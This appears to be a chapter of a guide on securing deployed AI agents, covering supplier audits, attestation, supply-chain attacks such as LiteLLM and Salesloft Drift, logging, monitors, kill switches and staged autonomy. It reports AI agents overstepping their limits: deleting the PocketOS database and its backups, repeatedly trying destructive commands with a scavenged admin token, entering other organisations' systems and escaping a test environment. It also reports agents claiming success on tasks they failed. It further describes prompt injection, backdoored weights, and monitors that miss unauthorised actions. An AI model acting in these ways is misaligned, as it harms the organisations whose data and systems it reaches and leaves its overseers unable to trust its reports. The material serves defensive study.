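Many companies send their suppliers a security questionnaire, but the answers are only the supplier's own claims. OpenAI suggests also asking outside vendors for their threat models and past security audits before connecting an agent to their services.

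### What the main audits examine

| Scheme | What it examines | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a company's stated controls worked over a period, according to an accounting firm | Systems and subjects that the company didn't include |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether a company has a working system for managing information security | Detailed test results, which the certificate doesn't contain |
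| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has a working system for managing AI, including impact assessments and oversight of suppliers | Whether a particular model is safe or accurate |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements, with continued monitoring | Features outside the authorised service, which may include the ordinary commercial version |
| Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI | A provider's answers to a questionnaire about AI controls, with outside certification at a higher level | Any outside audit, at the lowest level |

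A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of a company's controls on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked, usually over three to twelve months. Every report covers security, but the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A favourable report may therefore include no test of whether the company deletes customers' data.

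An ISO certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits each year. It is often a single page, so a customer should ask for the Statement of Applicability behind an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The statement lists the security controls the company has adopted and explains why it left others out.

These schemes do not normally measure how often prompt injection succeeds against a model. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest, but it covers how a company manages AI risks. A company can follow a sound process and still release a model that acts on instructions in a stranger's email.

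### Reading an audit report

Suppose the shop asks its provider for evidence in December 2026 and receives a 90-page SOC 2 Type II report. The auditor's opinion near the front is unqualified, meaning that the controls met the criteria in all important respects. The rest of the report is less reassuring:

| Part of the report | What the shop finds | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| System | The "Business Workspace" web app, its storage and its staff accounts | The model API that the support agent uses is outside the audit |
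| Period | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | The auditor didn't test anything after June |
| Subjects | Security and availability | The auditor didn't examine confidentiality commitments, such as deletion |
| Subcontractors | The company that runs the model servers is "carved out" | The shop needs separate evidence about that company |
| Exceptions | 2 of 25 sampled former employees kept their access, for 9 and 16 days | The shop should ask what they could reach and whether they used it |
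| Customer's duties | Customers must remove unused API keys | The auditor's conclusion assumes that the shop does this |

The AI service falls outside the audited system, so the report provides almost no evidence about the support agent. The report may be good enough for customers of the web app, so the provider hasn't necessarily misled anyone. But a manager who read only the auditor's opinion would probably file the report as proof that the API was secure.

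The shop should ask for a report that covers the API and includes confidentiality. The provider may also offer a "bridge letter" saying that nothing important has changed since June. The letter is the provider's own statement, even when it is attached to the audit.

A few exceptions are normal and don't have to rule a provider out. Even if the auditor had found no problems among 25 former employees, the true failure rate could have been as high as about 12%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for the redaction filter.

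### How attestation works

Attestation lets a customer check what a remote server is running instead of relying on last year's audit. It uses a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. A typical check goes like this:

1. The server starts from code built into its hardware, which also holds a secret signing key.
2. As each piece of software *sᵢ* loads, the hardware adds its hash to a running measurement, **mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(sᵢ))**. Here *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two values together. Changing any piece, or the order in which the pieces load, changes the final result.
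3. The client sends a random number. The hardware signs that number, the measurement and a public encryption key that belongs to the running software.
4. The client checks that the chip's manufacturer has certified the signing key. It also checks the random number, which prevents someone from replaying an old answer.
5. The client compares the measurement with a published value. If they match, it encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the measured software can read it.

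Attestation identifies the software, but doesn't show that it behaves well. A program that secretly copied every prompt would produce a valid attestation of itself. The published value is useful only if someone independent has examined the software it identifies.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles requests from Apple devices that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite, and devices send requests only to servers whose software is in the log. Apple also publishes the software and tools for running it on a Mac, so researchers can look for hidden storage. They work mostly from compiled programs, because Apple has released the source code for only some components.

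GPU-based services let organisations apply the same method to software they choose. Microsoft's Azure, for example, rents virtual machines that pair an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and attests its software, and the H100 separately attests its own state. The customer's software can check both before it releases the key to any data. This suits a company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines and wants to keep prompts from the cloud provider's administrators. The company has to calculate the expected measurement itself and recalculate it after each update.

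### Physical attacks on trusted hardware

In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on this kind of hardware, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker places a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. To save time, the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way, which can let an attacker recover secrets or put old data back. The equipment cost from about $50 to about $1,000.

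WireTap and TEE.fail were particularly damaging because they extracted keys used to sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. TEE.fail worked against recent Intel and AMD servers. It also undermined the protection of NVIDIA's GPUs, because that protection relies partly on the processor's attestation. None of the three attacks targeted Apple's chips.

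Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist such physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix for TEE.fail. Software updates can make particular attacks harder but can't replace the memory encryption built into existing chips. Attestation on these servers therefore remains useful against a remote intruder, or an administrator who can only log in, but not against someone who can open the machine. A customer who depends on it still needs evidence about who can enter the data centre, which a conventional audit can examine.

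### Signed models and downloaded weights

An organisation that downloads a model also needs to know that it received the right files. In model signing, the developer lists the hash of every file and signs the list with a private key. The organisation recalculates the hashes, compares them with the list, and checks the signature with the developer's public key. If an attacker has changed even one number in the weights, the check fails.

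A valid signature shows who signed the files and that they haven't changed since, but not that they were safe when signed. The developer may have trained the model on poisoned data, or an intruder may control the system that signs releases. The latter happened in October 2026 to LiteLLM, open-source software that many companies use to send requests to several providers' models. According to LiteLLM, its release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version.

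A signature also doesn't protect an organisation that trusts the wrong signer. ASD's ACSC warns of "squatting", in which attackers publish malicious tools or agents under legitimate or similar names. Attackers can do the same with models, so staff should get the developer's exact name and public key from the developer's own website, not from search results.

Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Python's pickle format allows this, while the safetensors format stores only the model's weights and a description of their layout. A repository that uses safetensors may still include Python scripts that the loading software can run. An organisation should prefer safetensors, refuse to run those scripts until someone has read them, and load the model for the first time in a sandbox without a network connection.

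Scanners can find known malicious code in model files, but they can't interpret billions of weights. A model with a backdoor could behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and no tester can try every phrase. So enforced limits on what an agent can reach still matter, even when the weights come from a reputable company.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components inside a program. An AI bill of materials also lists the model, its version and hash, the model it was developed from, and the main training datasets, if the developer discloses them. OpenAI points to a tool from OWASP, a non-profit security group, that generates these lists.

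The list is most useful after someone else has found a problem. In *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, Neely (2026) asks whether a company could say which systems used a compromised component and which keys it would need to change. A company with an up-to-date list can find the systems with a quick search, but to find the keys it also needs a record linking each system to its credentials.

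A bill of materials can't show that a listed component is malicious. It can also be incomplete, especially for a hosted model, where the customer sees little more than a name and version. A harmful component may also be installed automatically because another package requires it. The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* points out that a company could have installed LiteLLM this way without knowing it.

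### Changes after approval

An approval applies to the software that somebody examined, which may not be what the organisation is running a month later.

A provider can point a general model name at a new version without the customer changing any code. Customers can prevent this by choosing a dated version, until the provider retires that version, but the provider may still change the filters around the model. A shop that uses the model to answer emails can keep 200 past emails with staff-approved replies. It can run the emails through the model again before each planned change and once a month in between, and compare the new replies with the approved ones.

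Connectors are harder to verify because many run on the vendor's servers, and the organisation can't hash a program it doesn't have. The gateway already blocks new actions until someone has reviewed them. It can also save each tool's description at approval and block the tool if the description changes, since the model reads the descriptions when deciding what to use. ASD's ACSC notes that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends a standard format that avoids such language. Comparing descriptions won't detect a change in what a tool does if the vendor leaves the description the same.

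The usual mistake with software packages is to accept any recent version. The CyberSec Guru gives the example of `litellm>=1.80`, which permits every later release, including a malicious one. Specifying an exact version is better, and a lock file goes further by recording the version and hash of every package, including indirect dependencies, so that the installer rejects any file that doesn't match.

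### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to their systems, particularly Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. Salesloft held the OAuth tokens for these connections.

Salesloft traced the attack to its account on GitHub, the code-hosting service, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. The attackers had access to the account from as early as March. They downloaded code, added a guest user, and later reached Drift's cloud environment, where they obtained the tokens. When CyberScoop reported this, Salesloft hadn't explained how they got into the GitHub account or the cloud environment.

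*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues of Google and its security company Mandiant, 2025) describes how the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. They counted the records in each Salesforce system and exported them in bulk, including support cases. They then searched the exports for passwords and cloud keys, which customers and staff sometimes paste into support messages. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. On 28 August, Google warned that every token stored in or connected to Drift might be compromised, because the attackers had also used some to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

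Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen's figure of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. When CyberScoop compared two of Drift's customers in *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies, including more than 20 security vendors, had publicly said the attack affected them.

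Okta, which sells login systems, had configured its Salesforce account to accept Drift's token only from certain internet addresses. The attackers tried the stolen token from elsewhere and failed. Zscaler, a network security company, had no such limit, and the attackers took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases. Zscaler had stopped using Drift in July, but the token still worked when the attackers used it. The company had planned to retire the token by the end of August, after checking that nothing still depended on it.

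Zscaler's security chief told CyberScoop that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and probably hundreds of others. It would have helped if customers had limited where their tokens worked and revoked them on the day they stopped using the service.

Okta's security chief said address limits can require days or weeks of testing, though Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) notes that Drift had published its address ranges before the attack. Gainsight, another Salesforce add-on whose tokens attackers stole that October, had also published its ranges. Okta also recommends binding a token to the program that received it, so that using the token requires a private key as well. This would stop someone who had only copied the token, but an intruder who controlled Drift's own servers might have been able to use the key too, and to connect from a permitted address.

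### LiteLLM in March and October 2026

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026. The software often holds the keys to all of a company's model accounts, so it is a valuable target.

The March attack began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. Attackers published a malicious version of Trivy on 19 March. *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* (Korolevski and Polkovnychenko, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's build system took the newest version of the scanner without specifying a version or checking a hash. The malicious scanner could read the secrets in that system, and the attackers obtained the password or token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. On 24 March they used it to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI.

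Both versions stole cloud keys, passwords and other credentials. One contained a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so it could steal credentials even if no program on the machine ever used LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were available for about 40 minutes. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) says they were available for about three hours, and that LiteLLM is usually downloaded 3.4 million times a day. At that rate, there would have been between 94,000 and 425,000 downloads in that time, though many would have been of older, safe versions.

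Nobody has published a reliable count of victims. The CyberSec Guru reports that the security company CloudSEK examined about 434,000 stolen files and linked them to more than 2,500 organisations. A link means that an organisation's details appeared in the files, not that attackers entered its systems.

In October, attackers got a malicious release through LiteLLM's release process, even though LiteLLM had rebuilt that process with isolated environments and stronger checks and had brought in outside auditors. Jensen and Wang (2026) of LiteLLM, in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that someone had put in a public code repository in May. The exposed key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens. The attackers used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it (Arghire, 2026, *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain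 Attack*), and an approval step adds little protection when one intruder can act as both submitter and approver.

The malicious version was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes on 21 October, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*. Container images labelled `latest` and even `main-stable` contained it for almost an hour longer. The number of organisations that installed it is unknown.

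In March, customers could in principle have noticed that the new versions matched no official source code release. That check would have been much less useful in October, because the official pipeline produced and signed the malicious version. Pinning versions and hashes would have protected existing installations both times. LiteLLM's own container image was not affected by the March attack because it used pinned packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

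Waiting before installing anything new would also have worked, since PyPI or LiteLLM withdrew the malicious versions within hours. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* recommends both measures. But a fixed delay for every update would be a mistake, because it leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and LiteLLM has had serious ones, including a way to inject commands into its database. LiteLLM now sends fixes for its worst flaws to a private registry first, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from its published fix.

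### Checks for the support agent

If the broker on the shop's second server used LiteLLM to call the model, the malicious October version would have found the provider's key, the mail credential and the database password all in one place. The shop's firewall limits only the harness's server, so the malware could also have sent them to the attackers. The shop should extend the firewall rule so that the second server can connect only to the provider, the mail service and the shop's own systems.

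It then sets these checks:

| What the shop relies on | Before using it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | A contract, and a SOC 2 Type II report that covers the model API and confidentiality | Read the new report each year, starting with the system description |
| Hosted model | A dated version, tested on 200 past emails | Repeat the test monthly and before changing version |
| Packages and container images | Exact versions and hashes | Wait three days before ordinary updates |
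| Mail service | A token that works only from the second server's address | Revoke the token on the day the shop leaves the service |

The provider doesn't offer attestation, and the shop can accept that because each prompt contains so little information. If attackers are already using a flaw in software the shop runs, an employee should install the fix the same day, after checking that the maintainers have announced it somewhere other than the package site. If they haven't, the shop can switch the agent off and answer emails by hand until they do.

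## Logging, detecting and stopping harmful activity

The shop's staff can't switch the agent off until they notice that something is wrong, which can take a long time. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and one had gone undetected for months, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026).

### The record of one action

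Suppose a malicious email gets the support agent to request order 5522 while its token covers only order 5521. The database tool refuses. A useful log entry for this attempt, based on the minimum that OpenAI recommends collecting, would contain the following:

| Question | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 4 December 2026, 10:02:14 |
| Which request was it? | Request 70318 |
| Who was the agent acting for? | Customer 18213 |
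| Which agent made the request? | Support agent, release 41, with the dated model version |
| What was the task? | Ticket 904 |
| What had the agent read? | Email 2207 (reference number only) |
| What did it attempt? | Read order 5522 through the customer database tool |
| What authority did it use? | The token's reference number, not the token itself |
| Which rule decided the outcome? | "Order must match token": refused |
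| Did a person approve it? | Not required |
| What changed? | Nothing, and the database returned no data |

When an action goes ahead, its actual effect is the hardest part of the log to record correctly, because a command can do more than its name suggests. In one test in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked a coding agent to run a routine database update, and the command also deleted three tables. A log containing only the command would have looked normal. The paper's system ran the command in a sandbox first and reported that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB.

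An agent's account is poor evidence of what changed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that reported success on tasks they had failed. A simple statistical detector found 72% of these cases when it flagged a tenth of all runs, though half of the flagged runs were false alarms. The best reviewing model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found only 13% at the same flag rate. The shop should therefore take its record of what changed from the database or payment system.

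### Joining the logs

No single program records the whole event. The harness's log shows that the model requested order 5522 just after reading email 2207, which helps to explain the request, but it doesn't show whether the request reached the database. The proxy's log shows which outside connections the agent tried to make. The log from the database shows which records the database returned, but contains nothing about the email. If every program logs the same request number and their clocks agree, an employee can combine the three logs in minutes.

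A blocked attempt may not appear in the affected system's own log. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, one agent tried seven times to use a destructive command on a calendar service. It tried several credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file. A gate in front of the service blocked and logged every attempt, but the service's own log recorded none of them.

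### Keeping the agent away from the logs

An agent that can edit its log can remove the evidence of an attack, or delete it by accident while freeing disk space. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes storing records in a separate environment where agents can add entries but can't read or change old ones. The shop can do the same with a storage account at its cloud company that accepts new entries and blocks deletions for a year. The harness sends its entries through the second server, so its firewall rules stay the same.

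An attacker who controls the harness could still send false log entries, so the gateway and the database tool should write their own. A lookup that appears in the database tool's log but not in the harness's should raise an alarm. The gateway should also refuse requests when it can't write to the log, so that an attacker can't disable logging and then make requests that go unrecorded.

### Full prompts as a privacy risk

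Saving every prompt and reply in full is the easiest way to log an agent, but at the shop it would create a second copy of customers' complaints, names and orders, probably with weaker access rules than the database. It would also undo much of the benefit of zero data retention.

OpenAI recommends logging references and the details of each decision, with as little content as possible. The log entry above follows this advice by giving the email's number instead of its text. Staff who need the text can open the email in the mail service, where the agent has no permission to delete it. The harness has to save the refund scripts because their containers disappear after each run, but the scripts hold only prices and quantities. The shop keeps full prompts only for tickets that raise an alarm, so a reply that looked harmless at the time will be harder to investigate six months later.

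### Rules, usual behaviour and reviewing models

A fixed rule raises an alarm when a log entry meets a condition set in advance. For example, the shop might flag any ticket with three refused lookups. The rule is easy to run and explain, but an attacker can avoid it by stopping after two refusals.

Software can also learn what activity is normal and flag departures from it, which is called anomaly detection. If the agent normally sends about 20 replies an hour and suddenly sends 200, the software can flag the jump without a specific rule. This works less well when normal activity changes, as it would before Christmas, and a patient attacker can stay within the usual range. Agents are harder to monitor this way because they do so many different things. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), on finding unapproved agents on company computers, paired an agent with an ordinary program that ran the same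 script in the same way. A detector that looked only at behaviour had to flag both or miss both. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a literature review, found no work that directly addressed anomaly detection while an agent is executing a task.

A reviewing model reads all or part of the log and judges whether an action fits the task. It can detect a problem nobody wrote a rule for, but it costs more to run than rule-based checks and can make mistakes.

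*From Noise to Signal* (Henshaw and Karmakar, 2026) compared all three methods on 75 login scenarios, 51 of them suspicious. The researchers used Wazuh for fixed rules, OpenSearch for comparison with usual behaviour, and a small Llama model as the reviewer. The model did far better than the other two, particularly on 20 borderline cases, where it caught 16 and they caught four and three. The study tested logins rather than agents' actions. The researchers also gave the model a description of each scenario and a list of cues to look for, so its lead may be smaller on raw logs.

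To test models as reviewers of agents' actions, Zhang and colleagues replayed recorded runs of simulated office tasks and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge each action. In a second setup, fixed rules first chose which actions the model should examine. This cut token use by 69% and raised fewer false alarms, but missed more harmful runs. In some cases the rules had skipped the harmful action. Two of the skipped actions were clicks that the log identified only by a number, so nothing showed which button the agent had pressed.

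| Study | Method | Harmful cases caught | False alarms on harmless cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henshaw and Karmakar | Fixed rules | 16 of 51 | 1 of 24 |
| Henshaw and Karmakar | Comparison with usual behaviour | 13 of 51 | 0 of 24 |
| Henshaw and Karmakar | Reviewing model | 45 of 51 | 2 of 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Model reviews every action | 66 of 81 | 8 of 68 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rules choose, then model reviews | 59 of 81 | 4 of 68 |
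| Anthropic | Model reviews coding actions | 43 of 52 | About 40 of 10,000 |

These rates depend heavily on the test. On a different set of tasks, the rules-then-model arrangement raised false alarms on 24% of harmless runs instead of 6%. Anthropic's reviewer did much worse when tested on deliberately ambiguous instructions. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised got through. Some never reached the reviewing model, but it missed 70% of those that did. Anthropic's own analysis of its misses points to a similar weakness. The model usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user.

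### Why most alarms are false

About half of the runs in Zhang and colleagues' test were harmful, which is nothing like a normal week at the shop. Suppose the agent handles 500 tickets a day and one ticket in 5,000 contains an attack that gets it to attempt something harmful. That is one attack every ten days. The share of alarms that are real is

**d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))**

where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of tickets with an attack. With the rules-then-model figures (*d* = 0.728, *f* = 0.059 and *p* = 0.0002), the result is about 0.25%. Over ten days staff would get roughly 295 false alarms and have a 73% chance of one real one. In the test, 59 of the 63 alarms were real. The detector is the same in both cases, and only the number of attacks has changed.

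Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching a few extra attacks. If each ticket involved two actions and the shop's reviewing model matched Anthropic's rates, the model would raise about 40 false alarms in ten days, and one alarm in 50 would be real. Two employees can check four alarms a day, but if there were 30 a day, they would probably stop reading them carefully, just as people stop reading approval requests.

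When Anthropic's reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer method, so it usually needs just one retry after a false alarm. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

The shop can get better alarms by adding a few fake orders to its database and alerting staff when one is requested. No genuine ticket concerns these orders, so a request for one means an attack or a fault, unless someone mistyped an order number. Refused lookups of real orders are less informative, because customers often mention a second order in the same email. Staff can review those the next morning, since the database tool has already blocked them.

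### Stopping a task and revoking its access

Suppose an alarm arrives at 10:02 and an employee shuts down the harness. The model receives no more text, but the token issued at 10:00 is valid until 10:05, so anyone who has copied it and can reach the database tool can still use it. If the employee instead revokes the token and leaves the harness running, the agent can't read the order again, but it already has the order's details and can put them in a reply. A refund already in the queue will still go out at 10:00 the next morning unless somebody cancels it.

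OpenAI's guide therefore treats stopping work and revoking authority as separate operations, and recommends that responders be able to do both. At the shop, every tool request passes through the gateway, so a switch there that rejects all requests would block the agent even while old tokens remain valid. The switch would not recall an email that the mail service had already accepted.

Stopping a job on a large system also takes time. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that halts a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, and the software that runs the model refuses the job's next request for output. The delay occurs because this software temporarily stores earlier authorisations. If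 Control Room fails, the software refuses all requests until Control Room recovers.

The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research systems, not to agents that customers run, so the shop needs its own switch. The figure also covers only the time until the model stops producing output, so a database command that the agent sent a moment earlier could still finish.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 an AI agent destroyed a company's data in nine seconds, with no attacker involved. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes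 the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task.

The agent sent a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Railway's system carried it out, deleting the database and the backups stored with it, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The outage lasted 30 hours. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that three months of customer data had disappeared and that many people online blamed Crane.

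PocketOS depended entirely on Railway to recover its data. Railway first indicated that it could not restore the database or any backup, but by 27 April it had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Railway then extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to cover more cases.

Better monitoring would hardly have helped, because nobody can read an alarm and respond in nine seconds. A credential without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss. A delay before deletion, or a recent backup in a separate account that the agent's credential couldn't reach, would have made the loss easy to reverse. The agent's written "confession" does little to explain the cause, because a model asked to account for its actions produces plausible text whether or not it is accurate.

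Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

### The order of actions in an incident

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. For the support agent, the shop could write them out on one page:

1. Turn on the gateway's switch, which refuses every tool request, and then shut down the harness.
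2. Revoke the agent's tokens and certificate. If an attacker may have reached the second server, replace the provider's key, the mail credential and the database password too.
3. Cancel queued refunds and hold any replies that have not gone out.
4. Copy the logs and save an image of the affected server before anyone restarts or repairs it.
5. Use the request numbers to separate blocked attempts from completed ones, and search for the same pattern in other tickets.
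6. Restore damaged data from a backup made before the incident, and contact affected customers. Under UK and EU law, the shop normally has 72 hours from discovering a personal-data breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.
7. Fix the cause, repeat the attack to check the fix, and have the manager approve the restart.

The first three steps should take minutes, and staff should start them without waiting to understand the incident. Answering emails by hand for a morning disrupts the shop little. A hospital or bank may have to be more selective, because shutting down an agent there could interrupt essential work. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability and restricting automatic responses to limited actions that people have approved in advance. At the shop, the gateway may suspend a single ticket automatically, but a person decides whether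 to stop the whole agent.

### A drill

OpenAI recommends running practice exercises before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempt to send out sensitive data. The shop can run the data exercise in an afternoon. An employee creates two invented customers and signs in as the first, whose ticket includes an email with hidden instructions to look up the second customer's order and include it in the reply. The model may ignore those instructions, in which case the test wouldn't show whether the other safeguards work, so the employee also makes the harness send the forbidden request directly.

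The colleague on duty doesn't know when the drill will start. The shop checks these results:

| Check | Result the shop wants |
|---|---|
| Forbidden lookup | The database tool refuses it, and an alarm appears within one minute |
| Stopping | The gateway refuses all requests within five minutes of the alarm |
| Old token | A token issued before the stop no longer gets any data |
| Work under way | A test refund queued before the stop is not paid |
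| Records | A colleague who wasn't involved can reconstruct the event from the logs in 30 minutes |
| Backup | Yesterday's copy of the database opens on a separate server, with the right number of orders |

The employee has to try the old token within the five minutes, since after 10:05 it will fail simply because it has expired. The backup check is unrelated to the malicious email, but it is the check most relevant to PocketOS. The shop should also run the drill once while the manager is on holiday, because she may be the only person who knows the cloud account password.

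## Extending access and autonomy in stages

A successful drill shows that staff can stop the agent, but not how much they should let it do. The shop gave its agent full access on the first day. With the controls in place, it can restart the agent with very little access and add more as evidence accumulates.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The most cautious official advice comes from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In May 2026 six of their cyber security agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which several earlier examples came from. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five categories:

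| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The organisation sets the system up unsafely | Software checks permissions once, at start-up |
| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent switches off security updates to keep a system running |
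| Structural | Connected agents and tools spread each other's faults | Agents keep passing on unclear tasks until the system is overloaded, then accept invented results as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which decision caused the harm | Several agents jointly approve a wrong payment, and each holds part of the log |

One incident can fall into several categories. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent misread its task (behaviour), its credential allowed it to delete the database (privilege), and the backups were stored with the data (design).

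The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. They also suggest asking whether a low-value process could be dropped instead of automated. For the remaining tasks, they recommend deploying agents in phases, starting with a limited set of actions, gradually increasing access and autonomy, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand and when to roll back.

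These recommendations aren't fully consistent. An agent restricted to low-risk tasks has little room to progress, yet the guidance also explains how people should approve high-impact actions. The guidance probably means that organisations should use agents only for low-risk work until security practices and testing methods improve. But it doesn't define low risk or specify how much successful work would justify the next phase.

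In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice in slightly more positive terms, encouraging organisations to keep adopting AI but to begin with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve. It did so shortly after models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

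Under a strict reading of the guidance, the support agent would only answer general questions from the shop's help pages, since orders contain personal data and refunds involve money. The shop can argue that each ticket exposes only a few details of one order. If it lets the agent do more on that basis, the manager should record the decision as a departure from official advice.

### Anthropic's tiers

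Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) announced a guide that grades controls in three tiers. Under zero trust, no user or program gets access merely for being inside the company network. Systems check every request because an intruder may already be present.

The names of the tiers are confusing. Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) quotes the guide itself as using Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber also refers to Enterprise and Advanced tiers. "Advanced" can therefore mean the middle tier or the top one, so a customer should ask any supplier that uses the word which controls it has. With the guide's names, the tiers include the following:

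| | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended for | Small teams and early deployments | Most organisations | Regulated industries and national security |
| Identity | Cryptographic identity and short-lived tokens | Managed certificates and mutual TLS | Identity tied to security hardware, with attestation |
| Permissions | Roles, with everything else refused | Attributes, with temporary extra access | A new decision for every action |
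| Isolation | Services accept only callers they can identify | A sandbox for each agent | Hardware that protects data during processing |
| Response | Fixed alarm thresholds, with people sorting the alerts | Alarms based on usual behaviour, and automatic containment | Machine-learning analysis and automated response plans |

The shop's controls span more than one tier. Its database tool checks every lookup, as in the Advanced tier, but most of its alarms use fixed thresholds. It also reaches the model with an ordinary API key, which the guide treats as a gap even if the shop changes the key regularly. According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, the guide describes today's Enterprise controls as the likely future minimum. An organisation therefore needs to recheck its tier.

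*Zero Trust, Zero Citations* criticises Anthropic's guide for having no named authors and no references. It also finds factual errors. The guide traces zero trust to a 1994 thesis, then skips to 2020, omitting John Kindervag, who popularised the model in 2010. It gives all US federal agencies a single 2027 deadline that never existed. The critic still calls the security content competent, and most of the controls are well established. But without sources, readers can't tell why a control belongs in one tier instead of another, so they should treat the tier boundaries as Anthropic's judgement.

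### OpenAI's gate and NVIDIA's profiles

OpenAI recommends an "expansion gate" rather than tiers. This is a review that an organisation carries out before it increases an agent's reach. Staff document how the agent could fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. They also confirm that someone has approved the additional authority, and that monitoring and recovery will still work after the change. The review suits any agent, but OpenAI sets no standard for passing it, so a hurried team could fill in the document and proceed.

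NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* starts from the type of work and lists the configuration it requires:

| Profile | Typical work | Required configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated | Coding with disposable data | No live credentials, a restricted network and recorded sessions |
| Connected | Development work with approved services | Short-lived identity, masked data, rate and spending limits, and full logs |
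| Production | Changes to live systems or data | Access limited to the task, independent checks, and human approval for high-impact actions |
| Adversarial | Attack tests, or models without their usual safeguards | Communication blocked by default, automatic quarantine and the strongest isolation |

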